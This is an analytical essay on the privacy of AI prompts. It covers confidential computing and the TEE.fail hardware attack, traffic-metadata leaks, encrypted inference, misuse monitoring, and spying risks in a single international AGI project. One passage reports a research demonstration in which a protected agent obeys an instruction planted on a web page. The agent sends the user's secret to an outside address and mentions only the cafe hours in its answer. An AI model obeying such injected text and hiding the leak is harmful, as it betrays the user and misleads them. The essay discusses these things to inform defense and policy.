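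### How confidential computing works

Encryption ordinarily protects data while it is stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but not while a computer is working on it. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains that a prompt is readable in the machine's memory while the model processes it. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes its main parts and how they work together.

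1. The provider starts its software in a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts this area's memory, so the machine's administrators see only scrambled data.
2. The processor computes a measurement, which is a short fingerprint of the software and settings it has loaded. Changing one line of the code produces a different fingerprint.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key that the chipmaker vouches for. This signed statement is the attestation.
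4. The user's device checks the signature. It also compares the measurement with the published fingerprint of code that the user or an independent auditor has examined.
5. If everything matches, the device opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area and sends the prompt. Otherwise it sends nothing.
6. The software decrypts the prompt. The processor encrypts it again to pass it to the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the model, which has a protected area of its own. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes this transfer. The model works on the readable text there, and the answer leaves the protected hardware encrypted.

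Apple, Google and Meta already run services of this kind, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. The Canadian company Cohere added the technology to a product for businesses in September 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that on November 25 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a trial with a small group of customers. OpenAI's other customers still have to rely on its promises.

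An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. Shiina and colleagues point out that a program in a protected area can still write to a disk or send data over the network, so someone has to check that the code doesn't copy prompts elsewhere. Cohere plans to publish its code so that outside auditors can do this, though they would have to repeat the check after every update.

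The user's device must also run the check and report the true result. Many people use a model through the provider's own app, and the provider could give a chosen target a version that reports success without checking anything. A ministry can avoid this by using software from someone else.

Agents can also leak data, because they often have to send it out of the protected area to do their work. In a demonstration by Shiina and colleagues, a user told a protected agent a secret and asked it not to pass the secret on. Later the user asked for a cafe's opening hours. The agent opened a web page that contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address. The agent did so, and its answer mentioned only the opening hours.

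The researchers built a system that keeps a log of what is about to leave the protected area, who will receive it and why. The user can read this log and detect any change the provider makes to it. The log can't prevent a leak, but it lets the user discover one. In a test with agents, it added only about 0.5 percent to the time they needed.

Users must also trust the chipmakers, chiefly Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which are all American. A government with authority over them might demand the means to sign false attestations. No such demand appears to be public, but because one is possible, confidential computing partly replaces trust in one hub with trust in another. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, also doubt that protected hardware can reconcile AI features with private messaging.

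### TEE.fail and the owner of the building

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone who controls the machines can defeat the protection without the chipmaker's help. They built a device that sits between a server's memory and its main board and records the traffic between them. It cost less than $1,000, using secondhand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

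The traffic is encrypted, but whenever the processor writes the same data to the same place in memory, the encrypted version is the same too. Someone who has seen the encrypted versions of enough known data can therefore recognize that data when it is written there again, without decrypting it. By making such comparisons, the researchers extracted a key that Intel's system uses to authenticate attestations.

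With this key, they could forge attestations for unprotected software. They also used an attestation from a different computer to pass the check for Nvidia's protected GPUs while running the work on unprotected hardware. AMD's newest server processors were vulnerable to the same kind of eavesdropping.

The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its operating system. A remote hacker might gain control of the operating system but couldn't attach the device. A provider that owns the building can do both and take as long as it likes. It would need to attack only one server, which it could do in a laboratory, because the extracted key can sign forged attestations that pass off any ordinary server as a protected one.

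The chipmakers replied that their products aren't meant to stop this. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix. Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model" the technology is supposed to address.

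TEE.fail matters most to customers who want protection from the cloud provider itself, such as a foreign ministry, because it undermines the guarantee they most need. A company that trusts its provider and worries about hackers loses little. Confidential computing still gives the ministry some protection, because the provider would have to commit deliberate fraud to read its prompts, and the employees involved could expose the fraud. Without confidential computing, an administrator might be able to copy the prompts with a few commands.

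A complete fix isn't close. Chuang and colleagues report that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing Intel processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for better hardware as unrealistic. Intel once made chips for personal computers that encrypted the same data differently each time, but discontinued that technology, partly because of its effect on performance.

Some services now check that a server is in a data center they consider secure. This helps against strangers who rent out machines, but not against a provider that runs the data center. A ministry would be safer if the machines belonged to a company independent of the AI provider, preferably one in another country. The provider would then need that company's help, or a spy on its staff, to attach a device.

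### What encrypted traffic reveals

Confidential computing doesn't hide the timing or volume of encrypted traffic from the provider or from anyone who taps the cable. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) found that this metadata can be enough to infer the topic of a prompt.

Chatbots usually send an answer while the model is still writing it, one or a few tokens at a time. Encryption scrambles each piece but hardly changes its length, so a piece containing "no" is shorter than one containing "prosecution". The sizes of the pieces and the pauses between them form a pattern that depends on the answer, and therefore on the question.

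McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested this on 28 models. They asked each model about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings and sent each wording 100 times. They mixed these prompts with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. Then they trained classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, to recognize the money-laundering traffic, and tested them on 20 wordings left out of training.

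The researchers scored each classifier on how many of the target conversations it found and how often it was right when it flagged one. A perfect classifier would score 100 percent, and random guessing would score about 50. The best classifier scored at least 97 percent on 17 of the 28 models and 71 percent on the most resistant one.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering, an observer could find a fifth of these conversations for the same 17 models without any false alarms. The test was too small to establish this. Even a classifier that raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions could plausibly have an actual false-alarm rate as high as one in 4,000. At that rate, it would raise two or three false alarms for every 10,000 unrelated conversations and have only a 20 percent chance of catching the one about money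 laundering, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. However, an observer who collected more training data, or watched the same user for weeks, would probably do better than the researchers did.

OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Several other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to the pieces of an answer. In a test on one model, this padding reduced the classifier's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, although Microsoft says the remaining risk is no longer practical.

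In simulations, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but helped little with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Adding dummy packets also helped, but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Users willing to wait can avoid much of the problem by having the whole answer sent at once. An observer can then see only its length and how long it took.

### Computing on encrypted data

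A server can also calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose a user wants to have a server double the number 7 without revealing it. The user adds a secret key, 100, and sends 107. The server doubles this and returns 214. The user subtracts twice the key, 200, and gets 14.

Real systems use fully homomorphic encryption, which is much stronger and allows both addition and multiplication on encrypted data. These two operations are enough to approximate everything a language model does, but the work is slow. Programmers have to replace steps such as division with long formulas that give nearly the same result. Encrypted data can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server has to refresh it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. Encrypted computing also needs far more memory. *Cerium* (2025) describes running Llama-3-8B, a model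 with 8 billion parameters, under encryption as a terabyte-scale workload, although the model normally takes only about 16 gigabytes.

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) hides a prompt from the provider, the chipmaker and the owner of the building that houses the server, because only the user's device holds the key. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* that the server still learns the prompt's length and how long the computation takes. They also assume that the server computes correctly, but a dishonest server might return a wrong answer without the user noticing.

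The latest results all concern Llama models with 8 billion parameters. A model processes the prompt before it writes the answer. Fan and colleagues' system took 366 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Writing the answer is slower still. With the system in *ROSETTA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each token took between five and seven minutes on one A100, an older GPU.

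The startup Belfort has since made encrypted models much faster. On November 30, 2026, it released Bel-0, which starts answering within five seconds and writes about two tokens a second on eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, according to *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026). *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this is about 70 times slower than a normal chatbot. Belfort calls Bel-0 a research preview and advises using it only with test data.

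At two tokens a second, an answer of 500 tokens takes about four minutes. If each set of eight GPUs served one person at a time and each GPU cost $4 an hour to rent, a million tokens of answers would cost about $4,400. The 10,000 officials in the earlier example send 200,000 prompts a day. If each answer had 300 tokens, they would need almost 2,800 GPUs running day and night.

A model with 8 billion parameters also runs on a good laptop, so an official who finds such a model good enough has little reason to send encrypted prompts to a hosted copy. The method would matter most for models that users can't download or can't afford to run. According to Anthropic's paper with Irregular, the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, and encrypted computing is too immature for AI at the scale and speed required.

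Specialized chips may change this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*, Intel's chip performs the underlying operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core server processor. The gain over the GPUs that run Bel-0 would be smaller, because GPUs already do this work much faster than ordinary processors. Belfort aims to make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029.

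### Privacy and the search for attackers

If prompts are hidden so that a provider can't spy on its users, the provider also can't read them to look for criminals. OpenAI discovered the Chinese plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi because it could read what the user had written. With a fully confidential service, ChatGPT could still have refused to help, but nobody at OpenAI would have learned of the plan.

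The provider would still have metadata, but it could no longer connect requests that seem harmless individually. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest that someone is preparing a cyberattack.

One proposed compromise is Private Safety Processing, a monitoring system that OpenAI announced in August 2026. It sends OpenAI's staff only a limited warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), customers can keep the data themselves or have OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. ContentGrip's *Can zero-retention AI still catch harmful use?* adds that customers can investigate a warning themselves, and may share more with OpenAI to appeal a penalty.

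This should work well when an employee or an intruder misuses an honest company's account, because the company wants to know, but it works badly when the customer is the attacker. A Chinese police unit, for example, would have been very unlikely to report its own operation to OpenAI. The provider could close an account based on the warning alone, but some innocent customers would lose service because of false alarms that the provider's staff couldn't check.

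MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests building misuse checks into the process that runs the model, so that nobody has to collect users' chats. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. With attestation, the provider could show regulators that every request had passed through the check. In a discussion of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that such monitoring would make it much easier for governments to introduce the kind that destroys privacy.

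The objection has some force, because even a very short warning can reveal a secret. If a system can report 16 kinds of misuse at four levels of severity, each warning can take 64 forms. That is 6 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store one letter and too little to reconstruct a cabinet paper. But if someone added "sanctions" to the list of things to look for, a single bit would reveal that a ministry was working on them.

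The compromise therefore depends on who controls the list. If the list is part of the attested software, changing it changes the measurement, and users can refuse to send prompts until they know what changed. This protects them only as long as nobody forges the attestation. With a log like Shiina and colleagues', users could also read every warning sent about them, but attackers could use it to learn that the provider had noticed them.

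## What this intelligence would be worth to a single AGI project

Some researchers have proposed that one government or a group of governments run the only project developing the most capable AI. They mainly want to slow a dangerous race and keep any one country from dominating the rest. Such a project would receive prompts from much of the world, but the main published plans contain almost nothing about who could read those prompts.

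### Proposals for a single project

One of the most detailed plans is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress. Under its draft treaty, nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop AGI. Members would need the project's approval to train the most advanced models elsewhere.

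The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would require two-thirds of the votes, and Forethought also wants two-thirds of the founders to agree to them. Half of the computing hardware would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. To guard against an American takeover, the founders would encrypt the model's parameters and divide them among themselves, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centers.

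Other countries that stop training frontier models could buy access to the models the project opens to outsiders. They would also get a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse to stop would lose all AI-related trade.

The plan has no rule on users' prompts or logs, so the company that runs the models would probably hold them. If that company is American, the US government could demand them under US law. Founders that host data centers would have physical access to the machines, which can be enough to defeat protected hardware. Access to prompts isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could probably authorize it with its own votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the other countries would influence only a few decisions while the United States ran the project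 day to day. Those countries would have no automatic right to see prompts or to learn who was reading them. Non-members could appeal to the promise about sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether spying violates sovereignty.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone and recommends seven safeguards, including a board with binding authority, internal auditors and protected channels for dissent. These are meant to catch dangerous AI, and none is about customers' records. Another proposal would leave AGI to a company whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. Shareholders could elect directors but would ordinarily have no right to inspect what customers send.

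Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) concentrates on how the organization shared votes and profits, and doesn't discuss who listened to its traffic. According to NSA documents that the British journalist Duncan Campbell describes in *NSA*, a surveillance program that began in 1966 had a branch called ECHELON for collecting and processing Intelsat communications. Its first station was at Bude in Cornwall. The second, at Yakima in Washington state, opened in May 1973, three months after a new agreement capped the American share of Intelsat's votes at 40 percent, down from 60.1 percent at the start.

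The cap didn't stop the interception, because the NSA and its British counterpart had built their own receiving stations. A project member would find it harder to copy prompts. Anyone with a large enough dish could pick up a satellite's signals, but a spy who taps a cable gets only encrypted prompts. The member would need access to the project's own machines, and a member that hosted a data center would already have it.

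### Would the project learn more than earlier hubs did?

The best reason to think so is that users would send it material they used to keep to themselves. According to a summary of the European Parliament's *Echelon interception system*, the committee that investigated ECHELON pointed out in 2001 that companies mostly kept sensitive data inside the firm. Interception could reach only what they sent out. A company that gives an AI agent its files sends out the sensitive data too, and often explains what it plans to do with them.

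The project would also serve many sectors at once. Suppose a mining company asks an agent to plan a six-month shutdown, a battery maker in another country asks for substitutes for the metal it buys, and a third country's ministry drafts a law on stockpiling. None of them knows the others' plans, but the project's owner could foresee a shortage of the metal and buy early. SWIFT's records covered payments, and Crypto AG's customers were mostly governments. PRISM reaches many sectors, but only through accounts that an analyst has already named, whereas the project's owner could cheaply have a model read everything users send.

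Industrial espionage has been very valuable in the past, at least to a country that was behind. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses reports from East German informants in the West between 1970 and 1989 to estimate that, without this spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The owner of the world's best AI would have less technology to copy, so it might gain more from learning what other countries plan to do than from stealing their inventions.

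Glitz and Meyersson also found that relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain. A model that can read everything is more likely to find those pieces. But if users withhold them, the project could receive 99 percent of users' documents and still miss most of the value.

Users have divided their work this way before. In the 1960s the US Defense Department wanted to use the civilian satellite network for everything except classified messages. A business can do the same with AI. According to the company Shisa AI, the hedge fund Bridgewater tested leading models on document analysis and couldn't get them above 80 percent, even with prompts its experts had written. It then trained an open-weight Chinese model on its experts' judgments and got 84.7 percent, at about one-fourteenth of the running cost. The comparison covered only six tasks. Using its own model also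 let Bridgewater keep its expertise from the AI companies.

Rival models would also take some of the traffic. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, came within a percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one important test of agents, at about a fifth of the cost. The gap is larger in hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a July 2026 test by British and American government institutes in which models attacked a simulated company network. China's Kimi K3, another open-weight model, completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got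 less from them.

Much of what the project learned would soon be out of date. Suppose a secret loses half its value every 30 days. A quarter of the value would remain if analysts took 60 days to find it and pass it on, compared with 98 percent if a model found it within a day. AI may also make secrets expire sooner, because organizations that work faster can change their plans more often. If secrets lost half their value every three days, a government that took a week to agree on a response would have only a fifth of the value left.

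Selective use is the most serious of these objections, because analysis cannot recover a document that a user never sent. The other objections are weaker, since better analysis can partly make up for information that goes out of date quickly, and a single project would by design have few rivals.

### When a state would use the service

A simple model shows which work a state might keep on the project's service. Suppose it uses the service for a task only if

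*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is the gain from using the project's AI instead of the best alternative, *p* is the added chance that the owner reads the material and uses it against the state, and *L* is the loss if that happens. All the numbers in the table are invented. The loss in the trade talks comes from the earlier example, in which country B read country A's prompts and A's beef exporters lost $190 million over ten years.

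| Task | Gain (*G*) | Chance of harm (*p*) | Loss (*L*) | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing public reports for a year | $2 million | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 | The project |
| Designing a vaccine | $500 million | 20% | $300 million | $60 million | The project |
| Preparing the beef talks | $2 million | 10% | $190 million | $19 million | Own machines |
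| Planning the country's defense | $50 million | 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | Own machines |

State A keeps using the service for editing because exposure would hardly matter. It also uses the service for vaccine research, which is secret and valuable, because the better AI is worth the risk. It moves the beef trade talks and the defense plans to its own machines. It would use the service for the trade talks only if it believed the chance of harm was below about 1 percent.

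A large lead in AI would change some of these choices. If the project's model became good enough to add $30 million to the value of A's preparations, A should use it even with a 10 percent chance of harm. Forethought's plan would make such a lead more likely, because members would need approval to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Releasing the project's model for users to run themselves would require two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block it. Forethought wants a monopoly so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments, but a monopoly would also bring more secrets onto the service.

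States don't know *p*, and the customers of Crypto AG greatly underestimated it. The person who chooses the tool also rarely bears the loss. An official can save an hour by pasting a cabinet paper into it, but the exporters are the ones harmed if the paper leaks.

Even a careful ministry can go wrong by judging each task separately. Suppose A's officials send 1,000 routine documents, each of which saves $500 of work and passes the test because it doesn't reveal the minimum quota on its own. If the whole set gives the owner a 1 percent chance of working out the minimum, the expected loss is $1.9 million, nearly four times the $500,000 saved.

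The owner can also withdraw the service. When the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, the company had to disable them for everyone. They came back about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). A state that relied on the service could face such an interruption at a bad moment even if the owner never read a prompt, and this risk should count against the gain.

Users' behavior so far is broadly consistent with the model. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Germany, France and the Netherlands had already moved public-sector systems off Microsoft, and that the European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with a French one over data collection. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that European companies were less willing to leave American providers because they expected isolation to make them less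 efficient. But Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that more companies are turning to open models to guarantee control of their data. Governments probably have more to lose from exposure, and worse tools hurt companies sooner. This is weak evidence, though, because many of these users were worried about losing access as well as about spying.

Few states could avoid the choice by building an equally capable model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. They think smaller states can realistically control where they run models and what happens to their data, but can't train models at the leaders' pace.

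### Using the intelligence without losing it

An owner that acts on what it reads may reveal that it is reading. Suppose country B runs the project and could save its $190 million in the beef talks by using A's prompts. B expects the prompts to be worth another $100 million a year for ten years. If using them in the talks carries a 20 percent chance that A finds out and stops using the AI, the expected loss is $200 million, slightly more than the gain, so B should not use them there.

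A scandal would probably affect every customer. If 50 governments sent equally valuable prompts and all of them would leave after a scandal, even a 1 percent chance of discovery would cost B an expected $500 million. The owner of a single project would therefore have a strong reason to save its intelligence for matters with much higher stakes than beef.

That reason weakens if users have no good alternative. If only one government in ten would leave, the same 1 percent chance costs $50 million, and B gains by using the prompts. A project with a monopoly could profitably exploit its users more often than a hub with competitors could. Some uses are also easier to hide than others. President Reagan's public account of Libya's messages helped make Iran suspicious of its cipher machines, but a negotiator who refuses to go above 41,000 tons reveals almost nothing.

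Cutting a user off creates a different problem, because the owner can no longer see what that user does. The CIA and the Saudi government once ran a web forum to attract extremists. It supplied a lot of intelligence, according to Gizmodo's *The Department of Defense Covertly Dismantled a Terrorist Message Board*. In 2008 the US military shut the forum down with a cyberattack because it believed the site was putting Americans at risk, as Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site* recounts. The military may have been right about the danger, but both governments lost a source of intelligence.

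Forethought's plan would exclude countries that keep training frontier models or attack members, and these are the countries that members would most want to watch. The project would learn about them only from the queries of suppliers, allies and careless officials who still used its AI. An owner that cared more about intelligence than punishment might offer a rival a weaker model instead of excluding it. The owner would then have to help with some of the rival's work to keep reading the rival's prompts.

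### Rules on access to users' data

Rules could make users more willing to trust the project, but only if someone can tell when the owner breaks them.

The founders could protect stored prompts the way Forethought would protect the model's parameters, by dividing the keys so that six of the nine founders must agree to open anything. Several governments would then know about every official request. But the five English-speaking founders already share intelligence and would need only one more country to reach six. The keys also wouldn't protect a prompt while the model is processing it. An engineer could copy the text at that moment without a key, and the other founders would have no record of it.

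Outside auditors could look for such copying if they had the right to examine the code, the machines and the network connections. They would have far more to search than the European overseer of SWIFT data in Washington, who has only one database to watch. If someone had tampered with one of 10,000 servers, auditors who inspected 100 at random would have a 1 percent chance of finding it.

Auditors without access can do much less. In 2000 the European Parliament set up a committee on ECHELON, whose members vowed to get the truth from the NSA. The committee found no formal proof of the system but concluded that its existence was no longer in doubt. It found no evidence that anyone had used the system to distort business competition. The Intercept's *After 27 Years, Reporter Who Exposed ECHELON Finds Vindication in Snowden Archive* (2015) quotes a boast from an internal NSA article that the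 agency's interests had been "protected" throughout the affair. That leaked article confirmed the system's existence 14 years after the committee's report. The committee had been right about that, but from the outside it couldn't establish what the agencies did with the messages.

Users could run tests of their own. Suppose a ministry puts a different false minimum into its prompts before each of ten minor negotiations, and the other side would stop just above that number one time in ten by chance. If it did so in at least four of the ten, luck would be a poor explanation, because it would produce that result only about once in 80 tries. The test would catch a careless owner but miss one that ignored minor negotiations and waited for something important.

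The engineers who run the system are the people most likely to notice secret copying. The dissent channels and whistleblower protections that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends for dangerous AI could also cover misuse of customers' data. Foreign members would need a channel that lets engineers report to them as well as to Washington. Without one, an American engineer who told Germany about a secret program would probably risk prosecution.

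Equal protection for non-members would be the hardest rule to check, because non-members have no votes, keys or auditors. Members that guard against one another might all agree to spy on non-members, and then none would want to report it. One remedy is to run the same software for everyone, so that whatever protects members' prompts also protects non-members' prompts. Users' devices could check the software's fingerprint, although an owner with physical control of the hardware might forge the result. Non-members would be safer with their own auditors and a share of the keys.

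The project might have good reason to grant this. In the beef example, A would bring its trade work back to the service if it believed the chance of harm had fallen below 1 percent. But if users trusted the rules and sent more secrets, the owner could gain more by secretly breaking those rules.

Finding a breach wouldn't guarantee a penalty. Under Forethought's draft, enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision that requires two-thirds of the votes. With 52 percent of them, the United States could block any action against itself. The other founders could still use the kill switches, but they would lose the AI too.
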